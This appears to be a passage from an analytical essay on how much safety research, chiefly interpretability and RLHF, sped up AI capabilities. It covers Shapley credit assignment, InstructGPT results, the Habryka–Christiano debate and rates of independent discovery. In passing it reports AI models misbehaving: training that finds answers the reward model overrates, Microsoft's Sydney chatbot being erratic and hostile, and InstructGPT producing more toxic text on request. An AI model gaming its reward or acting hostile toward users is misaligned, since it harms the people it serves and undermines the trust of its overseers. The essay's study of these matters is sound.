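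The recall test has a clearer history. *Kimi Linear* takes its version from *Zoology*, citing a close correlation between scores on the test and how well a model handles language. Kimi Delta Attention learned the task faster than Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 failed it under Moonshot's settings. The test probably helped Moonshot choose between designs, which is a smaller contribution than inventing one.

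People outside safety research also study the inside of models. Transformers tend to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens regardless of their content, an effect called an attention sink. *Kimi Linear* includes a gate on each layer's output partly to reduce this effect, citing a paper on gated attention. Removing the gate raised perplexity by 0.02.

### Dividing the credit

When several lines of research contribute to one design, how much credit each one gets depends on the rule used to divide it. Chan expressed his doubt in terms of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

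Suppose a new design brings powerful AI forward by 12 days, and that it required both research on linear attention and a good reason to test recall. If only interpretability research could have supplied that reason, the Shapley value assigns 6 days to each of the two fields, because each completes the design in half of the orders in which they could contribute.

Now suppose older research on recall could have supplied the reason just as well. Interpretability then completes the design in only one of the six possible orders of the three contributors, when linear attention comes first and interpretability second, so it gets 2 days. The recall research also gets 2, and linear attention gets 8. Interpretability's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference its absence would have made, is zero because the recall research would have supplied the same reason.

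The shares in a share-of-effort estimate have to add up to total progress, as Shapley values do and counterfactual impacts generally don't. In the case with two essential contributors, removing either one would eliminate all 12 days of progress, so their counterfactual impacts add up to 24. But someone deciding whether to publish needs the counterfactual impact, because publishing adds only the progress that would not have happened otherwise.

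H3 falls between these two cases. The recall test was years old, but state-space researchers built a model around it within a year of the induction-heads paper and cited that paper as a reason. This is fairly good evidence that interpretability at least made H3 happen sooner. For Kimi K3, the evidence supports giving interpretability a much smaller share of the credit, because the central mechanism has its own history and the links to interpretability pass through several other papers.

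If Kimi Delta Attention contributed as much to K3's efficiency gain as each of the other changes did, its part would be about 1.2×, or roughly two months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Even if interpretability research gets a generous one-sixth of the credit, its contribution is a modest ten days or so, and only for companies that adopt the design. This estimate excludes savings from running the model, which may be worth more than the training savings now that models write long chains of reasoning.

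The case took more than four years to develop. Someone looking for side effects of the induction-heads paper in the summer of 2023 would have found H3 and Hyena, two designs that did not displace the transformer and later failed a harder version of their own test. Three years later, a mechanism with at least some connection to them was running in most of K3's layers. By then the connection was hard to trace, and a search for papers citing the induction-heads paper would not have found *Kimi Linear*.

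## The dispute over how much human-feedback research sped up AI

RLHF is the leading candidate for a safety project that greatly advanced capabilities as a side effect. Its influence can be traced without following chains of citations, because OpenAI used the method in its own products and named the research behind it. The people involved mostly agree on that history but disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success and the investment that followed.

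### From Atari games to ChatGPT

When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on human judgements was impractical because the judgements cost too much. He considered a demonstration with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. For the resulting 2017 paper, the team trained simple simulated robots and programs that play Atari games.

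In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that he also tried the method on LSTM language models that year, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up paper developed the method until it seemed ready for products.

The product version was InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three stages of training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

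Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a single ranking yields many comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to satisfy

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

People should prefer A to B about 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher.

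In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts and the researchers adjusted it to increase

r − β log(p/p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to its answer, and p₀ is the probability the supervised model assigned to it. The second term penalises the model for drifting far from the supervised version. Without this penalty, training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

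OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying developers in January 2022. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had used its alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) in a product. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

### What InstructGPT beat

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. People often cite this result as proof of how much RLHF matters. However, GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the result combines the effects of fine-tuning on written demonstrations and of reinforcement learning. The contractors also preferred the small model when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions.

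To separate the two stages, we need models of equal size. These are the results for the largest InstructGPT model against other versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters:

| Alternative | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks | 78% |
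| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such collection | 79% |

On the reward model's scale, 85% corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points and 73% to a lead of about 1.0. By that measure, reinforcement learning accounted for nearly 60% of the improvement over GPT-3, and the demonstrations accounted for the rest. This split is rough, because the 71% has a margin of error of four points and the same calculation would put the prompted GPT-3 slightly above the supervised model, although Ouyang and colleagues rank it below.

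The prompted version was also a weak test of what simple techniques could do. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the best one they found. Christiano had argued that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF and that other makeshift techniques could fix many obvious problems. The supervised model was clearly worse, but it still won slightly more than a quarter of its comparisons.

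Most of the contractors who judged the final models had also supplied the preferences used in training, which could inflate InstructGPT's score. The team therefore hired other contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The reward models also predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data almost as well as those of contractors in it, with 69.6% accuracy against 72.4%. So the models had not simply learned the tastes of a few individuals, though they may still have learned a style of answer that people like in a quick comparison but value less in use.

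### Large gains on one measure and little change on another

On the prompts that customers sent, RLHF and training on demonstrations improved GPT-3 more than a 135-fold increase in size did. If the small and large models had been trained on the same amount of text, that would be a compute-equivalent gain of more than 135×, well above most estimates of the transformer's gain when it was invented. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took only 1.6% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the supervised stage took about 0.1%.

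RLHF brought little overall gain on standard academic tests. It at first lowered GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the last stage. The model then beat GPT-3 on some tests, including one of common-sense reasoning, but still did worse on translation and on two tests of reading comprehension. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

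A researcher who applied the benchmark test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would therefore have found almost no capability externality in InstructGPT. OpenAI said this was because RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. On this account, RLHF mostly made the model easier to use. That makes it a smaller breakthrough in method than the transformer, but ease of use is a large part of what customers pay for.

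### The $10 billion argument

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

Christiano disputed both steps. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. In his view, it mattered more that the model was built to converse with ordinary users instead of serving developers, and that anyone could easily try it. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3 without the public noticing. ChatGPT suddenly made people aware of what the models could do, and Christiano expected that GPT-4 would have done so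 anyway a few months later.

He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. Investment in AI depended on OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's decisions, the surprising success of transformers and much else. He argued that if each of these got as generous a share of the credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

Habryka replied with a rough estimate. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could vary by about half depending on conditions, and that products accounted for about half of that variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of investment, and $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount. He found that share plausible for the most successful AI product of recent years.

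A later comment, apparently Christiano's, conceded that the objection about adding up had been too strong. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so the sizes of their effects can add up to more than the total standard deviation. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and so a variance of 100², or 10,000. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion in either direction contributes 10², or 100, so a hundred such causes could fit, where simple addition would allow only ten. But the causes here are not independent, since Microsoft's funding helped make ChatGPT possible and ChatGPT encouraged Microsoft to invest more.

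Once Habryka had explained how broadly he defined investment, he and Christiano disagreed much less. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%, and thought this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. If investment grew by 50% a year, an extra 2% would put spending about two and a half weeks ahead of schedule, and an extra 5% about six weeks. AI would speed up by less, because progress also depends on people and ideas.

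Christiano estimated that, overall, advanced AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as likely to speed up advanced AI as other AI spending, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies.

Their remaining disagreement about RLHF is larger than these figures suggest. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no percentage. If he would accept a tenth, a figure chosen only for illustration, his estimate for RLHF would be one to three days. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of 20 to 40. Most of the evidence that could narrow this gap concerns what a chatbot without RLHF would have been like.

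### Chatbots without reinforcement learning

OpenAI sold two models in 2022 that offer a partial comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter ran small tests and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, though he admitted he might have prompted the older model badly.

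This comparison understates what human feedback contributed. According to other commenters, OpenAI built text-davinci-002 partly by having people rate the model's answers and then training it to imitate the best ones. This method skips reinforcement learning but still depends on human ratings. The two models may also have started from different training text, so we can't safely attribute even the modest difference between them to the training method.

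The dispute next turned to Sydney, the often erratic and hostile chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took it as evidence that supervised training alone gives a product nobody can sell. The reply was that Microsoft had done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, did not. Since the claim about Sydney's training was a guess, the case is weak evidence either way.

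One suggestion in the thread would reconcile the two sides. Supervised training and RLHF may produce similar good answers, but RLHF may produce terrible ones less often, which is what a company mostly worries about when deciding whether to release a chatbot. If so, an average preference score would miss most of RLHF's commercial value.

The InstructGPT experiments give this idea little support. On a test designed to provoke offensive text, the supervised model was the least toxic version, although people also liked its answers least. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful answers, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic ones. It did invent facts less often on tasks such as summarising, at a rate of 21% against GPT-3's 41%. But OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during this training, so the results are weak evidence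 about a later model trained to refuse harmful requests.

### A wider accusation

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) revived and widened the dispute. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers drove a large part of frontier AI progress over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning.

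RLHF is only part of Ngo's case. At OpenAI, Amodei led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. John Schulman's team built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and Ngo remembers Schulman justifying it as a way to make models more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

Senior researchers at DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for them. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started the company's first large language model, Gopher. Irving later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. This is good evidence that RLHF was valuable to DeepMind, but Hassabis was comparing it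 with raw networks, not with Christiano's alternative, a network trained on good dialogues.

Ngo makes a similar mistake with InstructGPT. To rebut Christiano, he cites the 1.3-billion-parameter model's win over a larger model that he says had supervised fine-tuning. The chart he refers to measures every model by how often it beats the supervised one, but the win that Ouyang and colleagues report is over plain GPT-3. The result therefore doesn't show that RLHF is worth a hundredfold increase in size over supervised training. The 73% preference at equal size is the better evidence against Christiano, though it is much less dramatic.

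Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, also argued that the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to match the contractors' own preferences. Ngo at first thought this changed little, then agreed in a reply that it might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He said his main concern was that Christiano had published such a striking result but left it out of his assessment of RLHF's impact. That is a fair criticism of the assessment, but it doesn't establish how large the impact was.

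Ngo offers no estimate in weeks or dollars. He doubts that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Much of the evidence he gives comes from his own memory and conversations with colleagues. His account establishes that safety researchers were present at many of the important steps, but not how much later those steps would have come without them.

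Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team studying how to supervise advanced AI, accepted many of Ngo's examples. He thinks it is basically inevitable that progress on alignment will help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, but he said developers still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are. He wanted a more careful account of the benefits before concluding that the research had made things worse. Another commenter guessed that the safety community as a whole had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, far more than either Habryka or Christiano attributed to ChatGPT.

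Part of that difference comes from what people count. Amodei's team scaled up GPT-3 on purpose, so the added capability was not an unintended side effect of safety research. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling GPT-2. In the earlier exchange, he said the strongest argument that safety-minded people had done harm was their involvement in training language models, and that RLHF mattered less. Anyone who counts that work in the total must also count the people who did it when calculating safety research's share of the field.

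### The scaling-laws paper

The 2020 scaling-laws paper from the same team at OpenAI is another possible case. Amodei led the work and was the senior author. The paper reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training text and the compute grow. Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible.

This paper was the source of OpenAI's advice about model size, which DeepMind corrected in 2022. It may still have had a large effect on spending, because a company takes less risk in paying for a bigger model if it can predict how much better that model will be. A measure based on compute-equivalent gain would count the mistake in the advice but not the increase in confidence.

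Ngo cited the paper as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold anything back, but withdrew the claim after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Such a delay keeps a result from competitors while letting the company that found it use it immediately.

### Investment and competition

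Christiano's share-of-effort estimate starts from the field's total progress, including progress that investors paid for. Its weakness is that it divides this total according to effort. Extra investment buys chips and attracts researchers, but the amount invested depends on what customers want, which has little to do with how many people worked on the idea behind the product.

Lowering the estimate because safety researchers aren't trying to advance capabilities is especially doubtful for RLHF. Someone trying to make a model safer may be unlikely to find a better network design, but RLHF was an attempt to make models do what people want, and people pay for models that do. The aim of this kind of research is therefore a reason to expect a larger commercial effect than usual.

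The effect on competition is even harder to express as a number of days. Habryka worried less about the weeks lost than about Microsoft and Google joining the race, because he thought both were less careful than the existing AI labs and would make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies often favour rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden wave of powerful AI products might increase public support for regulation. Christiano thought an earlier public awakening was plausibly a good thing. An estimate of how much sooner AI arrives doesn't include these effects on competition, regulation and public opinion.

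Some of the acceleration may also be temporary. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly once they saw what it could do. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of going slower. Ngo objected that safety researchers have used the same argument to defend speeding up methods, investment and public understanding, and that if all of these speed up, little remains to slow progress later. One reply defended a narrower version, in which AI arrives sooner but then improves more slowly at the dangerous stage because the world has fewer chips. In that case, the same number of weeks would be lost, but losing them would do less harm.

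In the earlier example, safety research accounts for 2% of the field's progress, or 7.3 days a year. The lower estimate for RLHF, one to three days, is less than half of that yearly amount. The higher estimate, four to eight weeks, is as much acceleration as all safety research in the example would produce in about four to eight years.

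## Whether someone else would soon have had the same idea

Habryka and Christiano give such different estimates for RLHF partly because they disagree about how soon somebody else would have built a chatbot like ChatGPT. The same question comes up for any breakthrough. An idea's importance is how much slower AI would advance if nobody ever had it, but its counterfactual impact can be far smaller because another group may have been about to find it.

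Suppose a researcher publishes an idea today that another group would otherwise have published in nine months. The field gets nine extra months to build on the idea, so later progress comes at most nine months sooner, even if the idea is as important as the transformer. The actual speedup is usually smaller, because AI progress also depends on things the idea doesn't speed up, such as building new chip factories.

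This cap can fail if the early discovery changes more than the timing of ideas. A striking result might persuade investors to double their spending or draw another large company into a race, and the extra money and competition could last long after the nine months.

### How the cap thins the tail

In an earlier example, papers' effects followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7, a minimum of 0.1 days and a cap of 20 years, which gave a mean of 9.4 days. If rivals would find every idea within nine months, the cap falls to nine months and the mean to 3.3 days. About one paper in 255 then reaches the cap, compared with one in 2,500 before. These papers still account for about a third of the mean, and a random sample of 50 papers has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The lower cap therefore makes the average smaller and easier to estimate, but a short record of harmless papers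 is still weak evidence that the average is low.

In reality the delay varies from one idea to the next. To bring AI forward by more than x days, an idea must be worth more than x days, and rivals must need more than x days to find it. If importance and delay are unrelated and both follow Pareto distributions with a minimum of 1, with exponents α and β, the chance that both exceed x is

1/x^α × 1/x^β = 1/x^(α+β)

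The cap's tail exponent is the sum of the exponents for importance and delay, so its tail is thinner than either of theirs. If both exponents are 0.7, neither importance nor delay has a finite mean, but the cap has an exponent of 1.4 and a mean of 3.5.

However, an idea's importance is probably related to how long someone else would take to find it. If important ideas attract more researchers, rivals find them sooner, which makes the tail even thinner. But if the most important ideas are also the least obvious, rivals take longer to find them, and the cap does less to limit the largest effects.

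### How close others were to the transformer

Most of the transformer's parts existed before 2017. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system. In 2016, a team at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their model outperformed earlier ones and had far fewer parameters, although it ignored word order.

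In May 2017, about a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrence with convolutions and kept attention between the two languages. Like the transformer's inventors, they wanted to speed up training by processing words in parallel. Their system scored 25.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The smaller of the transformer paper's two main models scored 27.3 with about a third of the training compute.

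The Facebook system is the best evidence that rivals were close to the same idea, because a separate company was working on the same problem at the same time. The 2016 model is weaker evidence because one of its inventors, Jakob Uszkoreit, later helped invent the transformer. If his colleagues had never started the transformer project, he might not have pursued it elsewhere.

In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with fast weights, which work much like linear attention, but they had little influence for more than two decades. This suggests that the transformer could also have been delayed for a long time if its inventors had missed it. However, computers in the early 1990s were not capable of demonstrating the value of fast weights, so their long neglect may be weak evidence about 2017, when the chips were available and several companies wanted faster translation.

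The transformer's inventors seem more likely to have been one or two years ahead of everyone else than ten, though no one can check this. A lead that short would make the dispute about the size of the transformer's gain much less important. At the average rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 7.2× gain equals nearly two years of progress and a 352× gain about five and a half. If rivals needed only one more year, the transformer brought AI forward by at most a year on either estimate, apart from any effect on investment.

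Another design might also have done what transformers did. In an online discussion in 2021, one commenter argued that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, watched it stall, and left the field with small models. He thought this was evident because no better recurrent network had appeared. Someone replied that the outcome depends on what other researchers would have done instead, and that LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017.

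The reply is right that the slow progress of the transformer's competitors after 2017 does not show what would have happened without it, because researchers had much less reason to improve them once the transformer worked. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues don't show this either, because they compared the transformer with a standard LSTM and deliberately left out later variants such as xLSTM.

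Designs that now rival the transformer, such as Mamba and Kimi Linear, came six to eight years after it. Their inventors knew what performance was possible and could borrow methods for training large models. Kimi Linear still uses full attention in a quarter of its layers. These designs show that a strong language model doesn't need full attention in every layer, but not that anyone would have found an alternative by 2019.

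### How often people make the same discovery

The belief that someone else would soon have had the same idea rests on many historical cases. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents almost simultaneously. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

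In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person appears to have made. The legal scholar Lemley reports a similar pattern for technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Surveys of hundreds of significant inventions found that two or more teams had independently invented almost all of them, and many of the exceptions began with an accident or an experimental error.

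Discoveries made at "about the same time" can still be years apart. Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, counts at least six discoverers over a period of years. In AI, a gap of even two or three years would let a single publication have a very large effect.

The lists also overrepresent near-ties, which leave a record because both parties publish and often quarrel over who was first. A long gap usually leaves no record, since nobody has a reason to rediscover what is already in print. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, recognised part of this problem, noting that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He therefore thought that discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had yet identified well.

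Merton also pointed out that a published discovery may go unnoticed until someone makes it again. A rival with the same idea therefore ends the delay only if other people notice the idea and use it, which did not happen with fast weights in the 1990s.

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, reviews later attempts to measure how often simultaneous discovery happens across whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But 1.2% said it had happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

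Clancy converts these rates into a rough estimate of how long an idea would wait if its discoverer had dropped it. If a project takes a year and the yearly chance of rediscovery stays constant, the chance that nobody else has published the idea falls like this:

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Nobody after 1 year | Nobody after 5 years | Nobody after 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
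| 2.5% | 98% | 88% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 60% | 40% | 1% | almost 0% | 9 months |

Clancy takes the lowest rate as typical of an ordinary paper and uses 10% to illustrate an important one. A nine-month delay would require the 60% rate in the table, which is far above any average rate in these studies. But the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, so a 60% rate is believable for an obvious target. None of these figures come from AI, a crowded field where projects are often shorter.

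The protein data also show that more researchers pursue discoveries they expect to matter. Proteins with characteristics that predicted many citations attracted more teams. Proteins with several discoverers averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that the least replaceable ideas are important ones that don't look important beforehand.

How soon others find an idea depends on how valuable it looks at the time, which may be less than its eventual value. The transformer's full importance was hard to foresee, but faster and better translation was already worth a lot to Google and Facebook. Somebody would probably have pursued the design for that reason alone, and people would then have found its other uses.

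The cap is low for safety methods that obviously improve a product, because companies have their own reasons to look for them. It is higher for a finding about how networks compute that came from a question nobody else was asking. Unusual safety research is less likely to advance capabilities, but if it does, the field might otherwise have waited many years for the same result.

### Fundamentals and contingency

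In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano traced his dispute with Habryka to a persistent difference in how they explain events. Christiano gives more weight to fundamentals, such as the supply of chips or what customers want, while Habryka sees history as more contingent and random. Christiano said he finds Habryka's way of assigning causes implausible for other technologies as well as AI. He called replaceability a huge correction to the claim that ChatGPT caused $10 billion of investment, and thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

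Habryka thought the history of RLHF showed that nobody else was about to build it. He said GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half before ChatGPT, yet the only other capabilities-focused lab to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI. The gap was closer to two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind did train Sparrow with RLHF in that time, but under Irving, who had come from OpenAI.

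Christiano thought other companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have found RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away from the work if people had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

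The interval measures how long companies took to see that RLHF, a known method, was worth using in a public chatbot. It is a poor measure of how long rediscovery would have taken, because OpenAI had already published the basic method in 2017 and a version for language models in 2019. The delay supports Habryka's view, since rivals had the method and a strong commercial reason to use it. But OpenAI took just as long, and its underlying model improved a lot in the meantime, so part of the delay may have been the wait for a model good enough to make RLHF worthwhile.

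Habryka also recalled that before ChatGPT, defenders of RLHF told him that a lack of RLHF couldn't be holding back commercial AI, because if it were, capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. He allowed that he might have the details wrong. If he is right, his account is a reason to be cautious about the fundamentals view, which also assumes that companies quickly notice valuable opportunities.

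GPT-4's release in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's, puts a rough upper limit on how far the ChatGPT release advanced capabilities. It doesn't limit the estimate for RLHF, because GPT-4 was trained with RLHF too. If GPT-4 would have got the attention of the public and investors by itself, as Christiano expected, then ChatGPT brought that attention forward by about 15 weeks at most. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would be most or all of that time, while Christiano's is 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka can defend the higher estimate only if GPT-4 would have had less effect on its own, or if ChatGPT permanently changed the competition between companies.

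Anyone who discounts a paper's effect on capabilities because others would soon have written it should discount its contribution to safety for the same reason. If another company would have developed RLHF a year later, the original work also brought its safety benefits forward by only about a year. Christiano accepts this, but said that doing the work early was valuable because it let researchers start sooner on the next problem.

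### Does progress turn on a few insights?

The disagreement over fundamentals and contingency was also central to a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. Christiano argued that an extremely capable AI will follow slightly less capable ones that already affect the world nearly as much. Yudkowsky replied that a system built on 19 of the 20 critical insights may have far less than 95% of the ability. He argued that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not slightly slower aircraft, and that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added little to existing methods.

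This argument is about importance, and it can be right even if no single discoverer makes much difference. A field with 19 of the 20 insights may have few results and still be only months away from finding the last one. Rivals would take longer to find it if hardly anyone was looking. Yudkowsky also believed that few researchers were looking, because they get paid more for predictable improvements than for searching through unpromising ideas in the hope of finding another transformer.

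Christiano expected large jumps to become rarer as a field grows. He argued that a small group can easily make a huge improvement where few others have tried, but needs more and more luck once thousands of people are working on the problem. He conceded that the transformer was evidence against his view. He also predicted that within a few years it would be very surprising for one clever innovation to help as much as quadrupling the compute.

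OpenAI's reasoning models, which appeared three years later with an estimated gain of around 10×, are evidence against that prediction, although the estimate is uncertain and several older ideas contributed. But OpenAI's lead was short, because DeepSeek released a comparable model with public weights in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked, so an independent discovery would probably have taken longer.

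### Secret research and AI researchers

The more research companies keep secret, the harder it is to tell what a publication adds. If the leading company already uses an idea privately, a safety paper that contains it doesn't speed that company up. But the paper may still help rivals catch up months earlier, and so increase the pressure on the leader.

Secrecy can also make rivals slower to find an idea. Clancy describes how the First World War cut off scientists on each side from those on the other. The share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done extensive work on a type of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. If AI companies' research diverges in the same way, a published idea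 that all of them had missed could have a larger effect than it would in an open field. But AI companies are much less isolated than wartime scientists were, because staff move between them and each company can study the others' products.

AI systems that do research would shorten the delay before an idea is rediscovered by increasing the number of attempts. If an idea has a 2.5% yearly chance of rediscovery, ten times as many independent attempts would raise it to 22%, and a hundred times as many to 92%. With a hundred times as many, the chance of rediscovery would reach 50% in about three months instead of 27 years. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same ideas, so a hundred copies may add much less than a hundred independent researchers. A single paper could still matter most for the ideas that all the copies miss.

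A shorter delay before someone else would have had the same idea may not mean less harm. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a one-month lead contains as much progress as a ten-month lead does now. An estimate in days would then make the effect look small, even if the lead determined which company was ahead or left safety researchers too little time to respond.

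## How to estimate and publish when a few papers carry most of the effect

A researcher deciding whether to publish needs an estimate for that particular project. The average over all safety papers is a poor substitute because projects differ so much in their chance of producing a breakthrough. A better estimate considers the project's likely effect on capabilities separately from the small chance of a very large effect, and accounts for how soon someone else would have had the idea.

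Let o be the project's ordinary effect, meaning how far it would bring powerful AI forward if nothing remarkable came of it. Let p be the chance that it leads to a breakthrough. Let s be the size of that breakthrough, meaning how much later powerful AI would arrive if nobody ever had the idea, and let t be the time until another group would have had it. The breakthrough brings AI forward by at most the smaller of s and t, so the expected effect is about

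(1 − p) × o + p × (average of the smaller of s and t)

This leaves out any effect on investment or competition, which needs a separate estimate.

### Two invented projects

One project is a narrow evaluation that tests whether a model admits it failed a task. The other is a general theory of how networks learn, meant to predict a network's abilities from its data and training method.

We assume the theory's ordinary effect is ten minutes per paper, as in the earlier share-of-effort example. We assume five minutes for the evaluation because it doesn't change any model.

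The evaluation might still be a breakthrough, for instance if companies trained models against it and the models became much better at long tasks. Suppose the chance of this is one in a million, and that some company would have written a similar test within 30 days anyway. This possibility then adds less than three seconds to the expected effect. If the chance were a hundred times higher, the total would rise from five minutes to about nine, so even an error that large would hardly matter.

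For the theory, suppose a breakthrough is equally likely to be worth 100 days or 700 days (roughly the transformer's worth on the lower estimate), and that others are equally likely to need 90 days or 1,000 days to find it. The smaller of size and delay is then 90, 100, 90 or 700 days, and the average is 245. The cap must be applied to each case before averaging, because averaging first would mean comparing a size of 400 days with a delay of 545 and getting 400, which is far too high.

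The chance of a breakthrough is much harder to guess. Three colleagues might say one in 200, one in 2,000 and one in 20,000, which give expected effects of about 30 hours, three hours and half an hour. If there is no reason to trust one colleague more than the others, the right figure is the average, 11 hours. Nearly 90% of that average comes from the one-in-200 estimate.

| | Narrow evaluation | General theory |
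|---|---|---|
| Ordinary effect | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance of a breakthrough | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 540 |
| Average effect of a breakthrough | 30 days | 245 days |
| Expected effect | 5 minutes | 11 hours |
| Part of it due to breakthroughs | 1% | 98% |

No possible outcome of the theory project is close to its mean of 11 hours. The project has a 99.8% chance of bringing AI forward by ten minutes and about a 1 in 2,200 chance of bringing it forward by 700 days. A researcher who reports the mean should also report these figures and the colleagues' range of half an hour to 30 hours.

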